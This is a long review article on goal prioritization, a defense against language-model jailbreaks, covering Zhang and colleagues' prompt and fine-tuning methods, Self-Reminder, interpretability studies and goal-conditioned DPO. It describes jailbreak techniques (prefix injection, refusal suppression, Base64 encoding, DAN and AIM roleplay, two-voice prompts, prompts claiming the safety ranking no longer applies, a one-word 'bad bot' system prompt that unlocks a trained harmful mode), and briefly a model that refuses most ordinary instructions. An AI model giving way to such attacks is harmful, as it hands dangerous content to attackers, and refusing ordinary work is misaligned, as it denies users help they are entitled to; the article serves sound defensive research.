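# Goal prioritization: defending language models against jailbreaks by ranking safety above helpfulness

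## Jailbreaks as a conflict between helpfulness and safety

Goal prioritization defends large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model give an answer it would otherwise refuse. The defense is to tell a model, or train it, to rank safety above helpfulness when the two conflict. Zhang, Yang and two colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed it in November 2023 in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. Their proposal rests on a claim about why jailbreaks work. That claim needs to be examined separately, because a defense can work for reasons its inventors did not have in mind.

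To make a chat model, developers first train a base model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example prompts paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Developers use both methods to encourage useful answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous ones. The chat model will decline to explain how to make explosives where the base model might comply, although *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models also refuse some harmful requests.

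Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, usually wrapped in jailbreak prompts, that get a response judged harmful. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 50 jailbreak prompts with each of 20 harmful questions to get 1,000 test cases, and a small classifier fine-tuned from the language model RoBERTa labeled every response. ChatGPT with no added defense had an ASR of 66.4%. The classifier is about 96% accurate, so a difference of one or two percentage points between defenses may mean little.

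Other groups have a large language model judge responses using written rules. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reproduces the rules of HarmBench, a common safety benchmark, which require a yes-or-no verdict. A harmful answer counts as a successful attack even if it includes warnings, but a response that merely discusses the harmful behavior does not. Because the rules differ from paper to paper, ASRs from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

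### Two ways safety training fails

In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, and they tested each idea by building new attacks from it. Later writers on jailbreaks often return to their account.

Wei and colleagues called one failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which safety conflicts with the other two. In the running example, GPT-4 refuses a mildly harmful question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. The attacker then adds an innocent-looking instruction to begin the reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Training penalizes the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it produces the phrase, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. The wording of the phrase mattered, because GPT-4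 stopped giving the harmful answers when Wei and colleagues replaced it with "Hello!" In a related attack, they set rules that exclude the usual language of refusal. When they inverted the rules to invite an apology, the attack no longer worked on any prompt in the dataset.

The other failure is mismatched generalization, in which a request takes a form that safety training did not cover. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it when it was written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 from their pretraining text, but safety training probably contains few or no requests in it. Attacks based on the two failures succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 from the developers' own safety evaluations.

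The account remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but adds that the reasons for these failures are still poorly understood. Both kinds of attack appear when people improvise. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique. Attacks that set goals against each other appeared in 624 conversations and succeeded in 11.9% of them. Encoding and obfuscation appeared in 139 and succeeded in 9.4%. Requests with no technique succeeded in 6.4% of cases. Many conversations mixed techniques, and the most common family, roleplay and fictional framing (696 conversations, 15.1% success), is a separate category in this scheme, although Wei and colleagues had explained DAN, a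 famous roleplay prompt, by competing objectives.

### The goal-conflict hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues built on the conflict side of this picture. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training gives a model two goals, to be helpful and to be safe.
2. SFT and RLHF give no explicit guidance on which goal comes first.
3. The model therefore learns to refuse plain harmful requests, which resemble its training examples, but not unfamiliar ones that press it to be helpful.
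4. If someone states the ranking, the model can apply it to the unfamiliar cases as well.

The paper's example of a plain request is a question about sneaking into a movie theater without paying. A model refuses it because fine-tuning covered similar questions. If a user puts the question inside an elaborate game with its own rules, the model has no principle to apply.

In the November 2023 version of the paper, the Tsinghua group listed among its contributions that it had identified goal conflict as "the key reason" behind successful jailbreaks. In the June 2024 version, the group calls goal conflict one of the key reasons and presents the idea as a hypothesis. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the stronger one would also have to explain jailbreaks that use Base64-encoded requests, which may succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model prioritizes its goals.

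Few dispute that training pursues both helpfulness and safety. The claim that it leaves them unranked depends heavily on the word "explicit", because every refusal in the training data is an example of safety taking precedence. The hypothesis adds that models learn too narrow a lesson from these examples, so they refuse certain kinds of request but never learn a general rule about which goal comes first. This is plausible and fits the success of the stop-sign attacks, but those attacks would also succeed if the model had learned the rule and other training pressures overrode it. Wei and colleagues' account allows for this, since much of the pressure to continue a reply that begins with agreement comes from pretraining on ordinary text. That pressure isn't a goal of helpfulness, so an instruction to rank safety above helpfulness wouldn't demote it.

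Telling a model to put safety first improves its behavior only if the model detects that a request is unsafe. A model that fails to detect the harm in a disguised request can follow the ranking and still answer. So how well the defense works depends a good deal on whether a jailbroken model detects the harm but fails to refuse, or never detects it.

### Whether jailbroken models still register harm

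Researchers study this through a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token (a word or piece of a word). They average the states over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones to get a direction. The further a new prompt's state lies along that direction, the stronger its harm signal. They get a refusal signal in much the same way, by comparing states that precede refusals with states that precede compliance.

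*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, August 2026) is the most controlled study of roleplay. It paired each harmful request, drawn from two public benchmarks, with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format. Both were put into four roleplay wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario and task instructions, that left the request in plain view. Averaged over the wrappers, refusal rates in four open models fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

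They then measured how much of the internal difference between the twins remained under the roleplay wrapper. If r is the difference without roleplay and δ the difference with it, their score is (δ·r)/‖r‖², which is 1 when the difference keeps its full strength along the original direction and 0 when none remains in that direction. When roleplay had overturned a refusal, the score over the words of the request was still 0.75–0.80 in the later layers of the three models they could compare, but it was only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that introduce the assistant's answer. For requests that the models still refused with roleplay, the score at those tokens was higher, but still only 0.26–0.30.

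When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, the models refused again, in some settings for every request. Removing it from requests without roleplay produced non-refusal rates of up to 96.8%. They derived and tested these edits on the same requests, so the figures are exploratory. They tested related edits on new requests, but these also made the models refuse more harmless requests. When the edit targeted the scenario, such refusals rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. At least some of these edits therefore make the model more likely to refuse in general, without restoring its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The main comparison also has a confound, because the plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models came with a short system message and the roleplay requests did not. Gemma showed the same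 pattern with no system message in either condition.

This result fits the goal-conflict hypothesis very well. Information about harm reaches the model but then loses its influence on the answer, and a stated priority might help in that situation. Adding the wrapper's task instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points on average, while adding a persona on top of both raised it by another 12.4. This looks more like a conflict between instruction following and refusal than an effect of role-play. The study did not measure a helpfulness signal, however, so it does not show that helpfulness caused the information about harm to lose its influence.

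*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At the earlier position, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while at the later position, requests clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal barely overlap, with a reported cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

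To show that the harm and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the model's internal state for a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The second result is limited evidence because "No" is itself a refusal-like word. When a reader raised this point, the group agreed that the refusal direction may simply elicit such words and may not represent a decision to decline.

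In tests, some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. A detector using only the harm signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. So in most of these cases, the model had usable information about harm but answered anyway.

The effect on the two signals varies across other kinds of attack. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three attacks. The DAN persona prompt left the harm signal in place and suppressed refusal, much as in the roleplay study. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until it gets through, did the reverse and suppressed the harm signal. That signal came back strongly once the model was already writing its answer, too late to stop it. CodeAttack, which disguises the request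 as a programming task, suppressed both signals, and its prompts looked internally much like harmless ones. Only under DAN did the models register harm but not refuse.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that the two signals would rise together on harmful inputs. This training ties recognition of harm to refusal, as ranking goals is supposed to do, but without an actual ranking. On Llama, PAIR's success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0%. CodeAttack's fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, because the training had almost no signal to work with. A further round of preference training lowered CodeAttack's rate to 6.0%, so training can make such requests less likely to succeed.

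Ciphers show the same limit more clearly. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026) reports that detectors trained on hidden states scored 57–67% at picking out harmful biology requests in five ciphers, on a measure where 50% is chance. They scored 96–99% once the underlying model had learned to read the ciphers. A model that cannot read a request cannot usefully answer it either. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) leaves Llama-3.1-8B out of its Base64 test for that reason, and reports that about a fifth of the responses from two larger Qwen models passed a low threshold for harmfulness. The danger arises when a model reads a request well enough to answer it but its harm signal stays weak.

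Zhang and colleagues' results complicate this objection. Four prompts in their test set that encode or distort the request succeeded 21.2% of the time against both ChatGPT and GPT-4. With the priority stated in the prompt, they succeeded 1.2% of the time against both. These rates come from only 80 cases per model, and the prompt also asked for a short written assessment of the request before the answer, which may have helped the models recognize harm that they would have missed with the ranking alone.

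A weaker harm signal inside the model does not reliably go with a more successful attack. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) reports a persona prompt that reduced the signal comparatively little in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but still succeeded 96.88% of the time. This suggests that the prompt made the model comply in some other way. Helpfulness is the obvious candidate, but the paper's experiments on a helpfulness direction were preliminary and covered only one model, Vicuna 13B.

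The other gap concerns models that reason in writing before they answer. An ordinary chat model has to settle whether to refuse before its first word, so most of these studies look at the end of the prompt. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that the written reasoning affects whether the model refuses, and that removing the refusal direction changes behavior less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Reasoning models can still recognize a harmful request without refusing it. In those that do badly on safety tests, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that the refusal signal drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, after the reasoning is done. Better-aligned models show little or no such drop.

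## Stating the priority in the prompt

The simpler of the two defenses that Zhang and colleagues proposed gets an ordinary chat model to write something before it answers, much as reasoning models do. The developer puts a fixed block of text in front of every user message and doesn't change the model itself. Developers can therefore use the defense with models such as GPT-4, which outsiders can reach only through OpenAI's interface.

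### The parts of the prompt

The block begins with the priority instruction, in which the developer tells the model that it is a harmless and helpful assistant and must "always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal". In the next two sentences, the developer tells the model to refuse if answering could be unsafe or harmful, and otherwise to answer as thoroughly as possible.

Two worked examples come next, each with a user's question, the model's internal thoughts and a final response. In the first, a user asks how to get good grades. The model notes in one sentence that the query is safe, then gives a paragraph of study advice. The second example is itself a small jailbreak. The user poses as a cybersecurity expert, asks how to handle a denial-of-service attack (flooding a server with traffic until it fails), and then orders the model to forget that question and explain how to carry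 one out. In its thoughts, the model notes that attackers could exploit the steps and that safety has to come first, and it refuses in one line.

After the examples, the developer asks the model to consider the priority in its internal thoughts and then give its final response. The user's message comes at the end of the prompt. The developer can show users only the final response.

If a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, the model should write that the query is safe and then answer in full, much as it would have without the prompt. In one of the paper's harmful examples, the user asks how to break someone out of jail and tells ChatGPT to reply in two voices, its own and that of a character who never refuses. With no defense, ChatGPT refused in its own voice and then started listing methods in the other. With the goal-prioritization prompt, it wrote in its thoughts that the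 user wanted help with something illegal and harmful, that safety took priority, and that it could not play the character. Its final response was a refusal, with no second voice.

ChatGPT does not always apply the ranking in its thoughts. In another case, the user says they want to protect their car, asks how thieves break in, and tells ChatGPT to open its reply with a crude phrase. ChatGPT objects in its thoughts to the inappropriate language and disrespectful tone, and it refuses. Zhang and colleagues list this as a successful defense, but ChatGPT does not weigh safety against helpfulness anywhere in its thoughts.

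### How Self-Reminder differs

The natural comparison is Self-Reminder, an earlier defense that Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) described in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. It also needs only a prompt. Both before and after the user's message, the developer tells ChatGPT to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content.

Xie and colleagues took the idea partly from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to an intended behavior. They also noticed that many jailbreaks work by putting ChatGPT into a special "mode", such as a character without rules. They reasoned that a developer could similarly set a responsible mode by placing text around the user's message. Reminders on both sides of the message protected ChatGPT better than a reminder on only one side.

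Self-Reminder doesn't specify what a model should do when the responsible answer is the less useful one. A model could treat the reminder as advice about tone, and something like that happened in the two-voice jailbreak. ChatGPT added a sentence about respecting the law in its own voice, but still explained how to break someone out of jail in the unrestricted voice.

The two defenses overlap, though. In an example from Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT with Self-Reminder refuses to write a blackmail letter and explains that it prioritizes ethical considerations, although nobody had given it a ranking. Because a model can mention priorities without having been given any, such language in the internal thoughts is weak evidence that the stated ranking caused a refusal.

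### The test set and its judge

Zhang and colleagues ran their 1,000 test cases on seven models, including the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and several sizes of Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama on conversations with commercial chatbots. The 20 harmful questions were the ones that jailbreaks had most often got models to answer in *GPTFUZZER* (2023), a project on generating jailbreak prompts automatically. This choice makes jailbreak success rates without a defense high, which is useful for comparing defenses, but the rates are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks succeed in general.

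Of the 50 prompts, 39 are readable text written by people or by a language model rewriting human jailbreaks. They ask the model to play one or more roles, claim special privileges, or restrict how the model may reply. Of the other 11, four add character strings found by a search that uses a model's gradients, four encode or distort the question, and three combine methods. Against undefended ChatGPT, the 39 text prompts succeeded about 78% of the time and the other 11 about 24%, so the text prompts account for roughly 92% of the successes. The average therefore mostly measures resistance to text jailbreaks of the kind that circulated in 2023.

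The RoBERTa judge also comes from *GPTFUZZER*. Its developers collected 7,700 ChatGPT responses to jailbreak attempts, labeled them by hand, and trained the classifier on 80% of them. A response counts as a success if it gives the forbidden content, even with warnings attached. The remaining responses answered questions the classifier had not seen in training, and it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the safe ones. At that rate, a model that refused all 1,000 requests would still get an ASR of 2.7%. The error rate on short, stock refusals is probably lower.

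The RoBERTa classifier does much worse on unfamiliar material. *HarmBench* (2024) reports that it agreed with human labels only about 75% of the time on the benchmark's data, compared with 93% for HarmBench's own classifier. When a response opened with a refusal but then complied, the RoBERTa classifier was right only 69% of the time. A safety prompt that partly works might produce such responses, so the classifier may have missed some successful attacks on defended models. However, Zhang and colleagues' questions come from the data the classifier was built for, and errors of this kind could hardly explain a fall of more than 60 percentage points.

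### What the defense achieved

Average ASR over the 1,000 cases, for four of the seven models:

| Model | No defense | Self-Reminder | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

The 3.6% figure for ChatGPT comes from the version Zhang and colleagues published in August 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The first version gave 2.0%. The group reworded the prompt slightly between the two versions, which may explain the change.

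The first version breaks the results down by type of attack, and the gap between the defenses is widest for prompts that ask for several roles at once. Self-Reminder lowered ChatGPT's ASR on these prompts from 87.1% to 65.7%, and goal prioritization lowered it to 1.4%. On Vicuna-33B, they succeeded every time with no defense or with Self-Reminder, but 31.4% of the time with goal prioritization. But prompts that claim special privileges, for example by announcing a developer mode, succeeded slightly more often against Vicuna-7B with goal prioritization (79.2%) than without it (75.0%).

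Even an ASR of 3.6% means 36 successes, an average of 1.8 for each of the 20 questions. The judge may have counted some of these by mistake, but an attacker who tried all 50 prompts on one question could still have a fair chance of getting an answer.

### Are stronger models easier to defend?

Zhang and colleagues argue that stronger models face greater risks from jailbreaks but are also easier to steer toward resisting them, in both cases because they follow instructions better. The evidence for greater risk is narrow. In the first version, GPT-4 was the most vulnerable of the five models to prompts that combine methods, at 26.7% compared with 5.0% for ChatGPT, presumably because it could understand them. That figure comes from 60 cases, and GPT-4's overall undefended ASR was the lowest of the five.

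The claim about defense has better support. Goal prioritization removed about 39% of successful attacks on Vicuna-7B, 72% on Vicuna-33B, and 94–95% on GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The two Vicuna models provide the most useful comparison because they were built in much the same way and differ mainly in size. Self-Reminder shows no such trend between them and leaves the larger model with the higher attack success rate.

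Xie and colleagues had found that Self-Reminder reduced Vicuna-13B's ASR only from 86.7% to 69.6%. They argued that a reminder works only if the model already has values to be reminded of, and Vicuna's developers had not emphasized safety in training. This may be right about Self-Reminder, but the goal-prioritization results suggest that a larger model with little safety training can still follow an explicit rule about when to refuse, especially after seeing it applied. Safety training probably explains part of the remaining gap between Vicuna-33B and the OpenAI models, but the models also differ in capability, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes.

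Results on newer models only partly support the claim. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) tested safety-first system instructions, under the name "goal prioritization", against one newer attack. The attack succeeded less than 18% of the time on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more than 85% of the time on GPT-4o, a considerably stronger model than the ChatGPT of 2023.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their defense on GPT versions from early 2024. Results on newer versions should be compared with results from the same model without the defense, because OpenAI had been making its models more resistant to old jailbreaks. In *HarmBench*, with no added defense, human-written jailbreaks succeeded 24.5% of the time against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and 2.8% of the time against the November 2023 version. By early 2024, there were probably far fewer successful attacks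 of this kind for a prompt to prevent.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Researchers use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of a defense, to test how it holds up against someone trying to get around it. A fixed set of old jailbreaks cannot show this. Zhang and colleagues wrote four such prompts by hand to persuade the model that the stated ranking no longer applies. With these prompts, ChatGPT's ASR rose from 3.6% to 7.8%.

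They read this as considerable resilience, and 7.8% is still far below the undefended 66.4%. But the attacks more than doubled the success rate with very little effort. Nobody optimized the prompts against the defense, for instance by having a second model reword them after each refusal or by searching for effective strings of characters. The 7.8% also appears to be an average over the four prompts, whereas a real attacker would keep the best one and improve it. Xie and colleagues ran a similar adaptive test of Self-Reminder, using two hand-written prompts that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding instructions, and also found the defense generally robust. These tests show that simply contradicting the defense is not enough to defeat it, but they don't measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

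### Which part of the prompt does the work

Besides the ranking, Zhang and colleagues' goal prioritization prompt has an explicit rule for refusing, two worked examples and a written assessment before each answer, all of which Self-Reminder lacks. Any of these could account for part of the gap between 28.1% and 3.6% on ChatGPT.

The group removed two parts of the prompt, one at a time, to measure what each contributes. ChatGPT's ASR rose to 10.8% without the examples and to 10.5% without the internal thoughts, so both parts help. With either one removed, the prompt still does much better than Self-Reminder.

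The test without internal thoughts also removes the thoughts from the worked examples, so the examples no longer show the ranking being applied to a harmful request. The closing reminder changes from a request to consider the priority in the thoughts to a direct order to put safety first. The rise to 10.5% is the combined effect of all three changes.

In the first version's figures, removing the thoughts weakened the defense most against prompts that assign roles. Prompts with a single role succeeded 24.4% of the time, up from 1.9%, and prompts with several roles 17.9% of the time, up from 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the thoughts act as a buffer, letting the model examine a complicated request before it responds. The results also fit a more mechanical explanation. A model that must begin with an assessment cannot begin in character or with the attacker's chosen phrase, and Wei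 and colleagues had shown how much can depend on a response's opening words.

The ablation gives no sign that the thoughts help with encoded or distorted requests, though spelling out what the user is asking might be expected to help. None of the 80 such cases succeeded against ChatGPT without the thoughts, while 10% did without the examples. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the examples did more than the thoughts to stop these attacks.

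The published paper also compares seven variants of the prompt. Small changes of wording can matter. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly revise their reminder, a revised version that served the same purpose had a substantially lower ASR. But none of Zhang and colleagues' tests removes the priority instruction while keeping the examples and the thoughts. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the fall to 3.6% is due to ranking safety above helpfulness.

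Other studies offer only indirect evidence. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) compares several defenses that contain no ranking. The weakest showed the model two examples of safe responses and sometimes made its responses more harmful, so examples alone are unlikely to explain Zhang and colleagues' results. Another reminded the model about safety and had it analyze the user's intent before answering. This reduced harmful responses, although the model also refused many requests, so an assessment before the answer can help without any ranking of goals. In a September 2026 retest on Llama-3.1-8B, *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) found almost no difference between goal prioritization (6.2% average ASR) and Self-Reminder (6.4%).

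### From a working defense to a cause

Zhang and colleagues designed their defense around the goal-conflict hypothesis, which predicts that stating the ranking will lower ASR. The fall in ASR doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because several other explanations predict it too. The prompt may work because it draws attention to safety in general, makes the model assess the request before answering, controls the opening words of the response, or gives an example of refusing an insistent user.

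A better test would remove every mention of priority from the instruction, the sample thoughts and the closing reminder, and leave a plain rule to refuse harmful requests. An ASR that stayed near 3.6% would mean the ranking has little effect, while a rise toward Self-Reminder's 28.1% would show that it matters. Researchers could also reverse the ranking and change nothing else, to see whether the model follows the stated order or just reacts to mentions of safety.

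Even a clear result in favor of the ranking would show only that a stated priority can overcome a jailbreak, not that the jailbreak worked because the priority was missing. If GPT-4 gives a harmful answer mainly because pretraining makes it likely to continue a reply that has begun with agreement, a firm instruction to put safety first might still keep it from agreeing in the first place. The defense would then work even though the explanation of why jailbreaks succeed was wrong for that attack.

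## Training a model to follow either ranking

The prompt version of goal prioritization adds a long block of text to every message, and small models follow it poorly. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers who can retrain their model fine-tune it on the ranking. The fine-tuned model then needs only a short priority instruction before the user's message, with no worked examples.

The researchers trained the model on both a safety-first instruction and the opposite one, which ranks helpfulness above safety and calls for a harmful answer to a harmful question. If every training example had the same safety-first instruction, the model could learn the right answers while ignoring it. With both instructions in the training data, the question alone doesn't determine the answer, so the model has to use the instruction.

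### One harmful question, two training examples

Suppose a user asks for the steps of a denial-of-service attack, as in the defensive prompt's second example. With the safety-first instruction, the model's thoughts and refusal are much the same as in that example. With the helpfulness-first instruction, the model notes the danger in its thoughts but concludes that it still has to help, and gives the steps. A harmless question, such as how to get good grades, has the same answer under either ranking, so it appears only once in the training data, with one of the two instructions chosen at random.

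The harmless training data consists of 10,000 queries with answers by GPT-4. For the harmful part, Zhang and colleagues took 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, and wrapped each in a randomly chosen jailbreak prompt. They excluded the test set's jailbreak prompts from training. ChatGPT wrote the refusals, and Vicuna-13B wrote the harmful answers.

ChatGPT also wrote the internal thoughts. It received the query, the ranking and the finished response, and had to fill in thoughts that led to that response. The fine-tuned model instead writes its thoughts first and then an answer that follows from them.

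Training minimizes a cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the target text a higher probability. Let x be a harmful query and x′ a harmless one, and let gₕ and gₛ be the helpfulness-first and safety-first instructions. Each target consists of thoughts t and a response y. The loss has three terms:

L = −E₁[log P(yₕ, tₕ | x, gₕ)] − E₁[log P(yₛ, tₛ | x, gₛ)] − E₂[log P(y′, t′ | x′, gᵣ)]

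Here E₁ averages over the harmful queries, E₂ averages over the harmless ones, and gᵣ is the randomly chosen instruction. The first term rewards harmful answers when helpfulness comes first, the second rewards refusals when safety comes first, and the third rewards ordinary help. Because each term is a separate average, the harmful queries get two-thirds of the weight, although they make up only 1,000 of the 11,000 examples.

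### Results on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, which had no safety training. They compared their method with plain SFT, which uses only the harmless examples, and with aligned SFT, which adds the jailbreak queries paired with refusals. The table gives ASR on the same 1,000 cases as before and includes two ablations.

| Training | Llama2-13B | Llama2-7B |
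|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 71.0% | 69.6% |
| Aligned SFT | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Goal prioritization | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Without internal thoughts | 14.4% | 15.1% |
| Without helpfulness-first harmful answers | 8.0% | 7.0% |

The abstract reports a fall from 71.0% to 6.6% for Llama2-13B. The 71.0% comes from a model whose fine-tuning data contained no refusals, so any safety data would achieve most of that fall. The fall from 20.3% to 6.6% better measures what the method adds, and it is still large.

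Most of this gain is on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The training prompts were mainly roleplay and claims of special privileges. On privilege claims, aligned SFT already had an ASR of 0% on Llama2-13B, compared with 2.5% for goal prioritization. But on prompts that restrict how the model may reply, the ASR was 48.8% for aligned SFT and 13.1% for goal prioritization. On strings found by gradient search, the rates were 43.8% and 6.3%.

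In a harder test, the group removed all jailbreak prompts from training and left only the short harmful instructions. ASR on Llama2-13B was then 56.8% with aligned SFT and 34.0% with goal prioritization. This is the paper's closest test of whether a model can learn a ranking from plain requests and apply it to jailbreaks. The model did so to some extent, but about a third of the attacks still worked.

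The method also needed less data. Trained on 100 harmful queries, it had a lower ASR than aligned SFT trained on 500, although it uses each query in two training examples, both with written reasoning.

The advantage holds on other subjects too. On 3,255 jailbreak cases covering nine kinds of harm, including hate speech and privacy violations, Llama2-13B had an ASR of 13.1% with aligned SFT and 3.6% with goal prioritization. Goal prioritization had the higher ASR only on pornography, at 21.0% compared with 18.1%. The judge in this test counted any answer without a refusal as unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these answers were harmless, such as advice on using adult dating apps politely.

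### What the ablations say about the ranking

Removing the internal thoughts raised Llama2-13B's attack success rate by 7.8 percentage points. Removing the harmful answers, which also removed the opposed rankings, raised it by only 1.4 points. On Llama2-7B the increases were 10.5 and 2.4 points. So reasoning before the answer lowered the attack success rate much more than training on both rankings did.

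Aligned SFT has neither the opposed rankings nor the thoughts, so it can serve as a baseline for each alone. On Llama2-13B, the opposed rankings without thoughts lowered ASR from 20.3% to 14.4%, while the thoughts without opposed rankings lowered it to 8.0%. The comparison is rough because aligned SFT also lacks the priority instruction. Adding the opposed rankings to the thoughts lowered ASR by only another 1.4 points. Errors by the judge could explain a difference that small, though the effect was in the same direction on both models.

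A model trained without the helpfulness-first answers resisted jailbreaks almost as well as one trained with them, which fits poorly with the argument that motivated the design. According to that argument, a model trained without those answers should be free to ignore the priority instruction. Either it didn't ignore the instruction, or ignoring it did little damage.

Without thoughts, training on both rankings did no better than aligned SFT against prompts that restrict the reply. Llama2-13B had an ASR of 48.8% with either method, while Llama2-7B had 53.8% when trained on both rankings and 42.5% with aligned SFT. As in the prompt version, the thoughts may work by making the model examine the request, or simply by keeping the attacker from choosing the model's opening words.

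### Swapping the preferred answer

Maeng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on two opposite goals in *Goal-Conditioned DPO*, but without written reasoning. They ranked the system prompt, the text a developer supplies before the conversation, above the user's message. They credit the idea to reinforcement learning, where researchers relabel training data with alternative goals.

Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a system prompt g and a user message u, let r(y) = log[π(y | g, u) / π₀(y | g, u)], which measures how much more likely answer y has become under the model in training, π, than under a frozen copy of the original, π₀. The loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

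−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Ordinary DPO always prefers the safe answer. Maeng and colleagues keep the user's message and both answers the same, and swap which answer is preferred when the goal in the system prompt changes. The two system prompts differ by one word: the assistant is a "good bot" in one and a "bad bot" in the other.

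They trained Vicuna-7B on 400 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. They got the harmful answers by giving the same model the harmful requests inside a roleplay jailbreak called AIM. They then tested the trained model on plain requests and five jailbreaks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The average attack success rate fell from 67.1% to 5.0%. It was 14.6% with ordinary DPO and 17.5% in a retest of Zhang and colleagues' trained method.

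The gap between the two goal-based methods comes from one prompt, which tells the model to open with a crude phrase. It succeeded 99.2% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' method and 4.2% against goal-conditioned DPO. In the other five conditions, attacks succeeded on average about 1% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' method and about 5% against goal-conditioned DPO, because AIM still succeeded 21.7% of the time against the latter. The 99.2% rate is surprising because Zhang and colleagues' method makes the model write an assessment first. Perhaps the fine-tuned Vicuna wrote the phrase in place of its thoughts, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

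The opposed goals may do more to prevent blanket refusal than to stop attacks. On Llama2-7B-chat, which already had safety training, ordinary DPO had a slightly lower ASR than goal-conditioned DPO (1.3% compared with 1.7%). But the model trained with ordinary DPO refused most ordinary instructions, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 5.62 to 1.23 out of 10, compared with 6.08 for goal-conditioned DPO. A model trained only to prefer safe answers can meet that objective by refusing nearly everything, which training on both preferences prevents. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, however, general performance was about the same without the helpfulness-first answers.

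### The learned harmful mode

Training on both rankings is dangerous because it teaches the model to answer harmful questions whenever an instruction puts helpfulness first, and an attacker may find a way to give that instruction.

Zhang and colleagues tested their four adaptive prompts only on ChatGPT with the defensive prompt, not on the fine-tuned Llama models. One of the adaptive prompts contains an apology for an oversight, followed by an instruction to prioritize responses to user questions. The Llama models had been trained to follow instructions much like that one, so testing them mattered most.

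Maeng and colleagues provide some evidence by giving the trained models the opposite goal. With Zhang and colleagues' method, average ASR on Vicuna-7B rose from 17.5% to 31.5%. Most of the increase came from AIM, which went from 0% to 57.5%. Plain harmful requests stayed at 0.8%, possibly because the harmful examples in training all used jailbreak prompts. The model therefore had a harmful mode, but a weak one. Its weakness is reassuring about the risk, but it also suggests that the model only partly learned to follow the stated ranking, which was the purpose of training on both.

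Goal-conditioned DPO had the reverse problem. Under the "bad bot" system prompt, its average attack success rate was 88.1%, and it answered 96.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 20.0% for the original Vicuna. Changing one word in the system prompt made a well-defended model more dangerous than the original. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can alter the system prompt could undo the defense.

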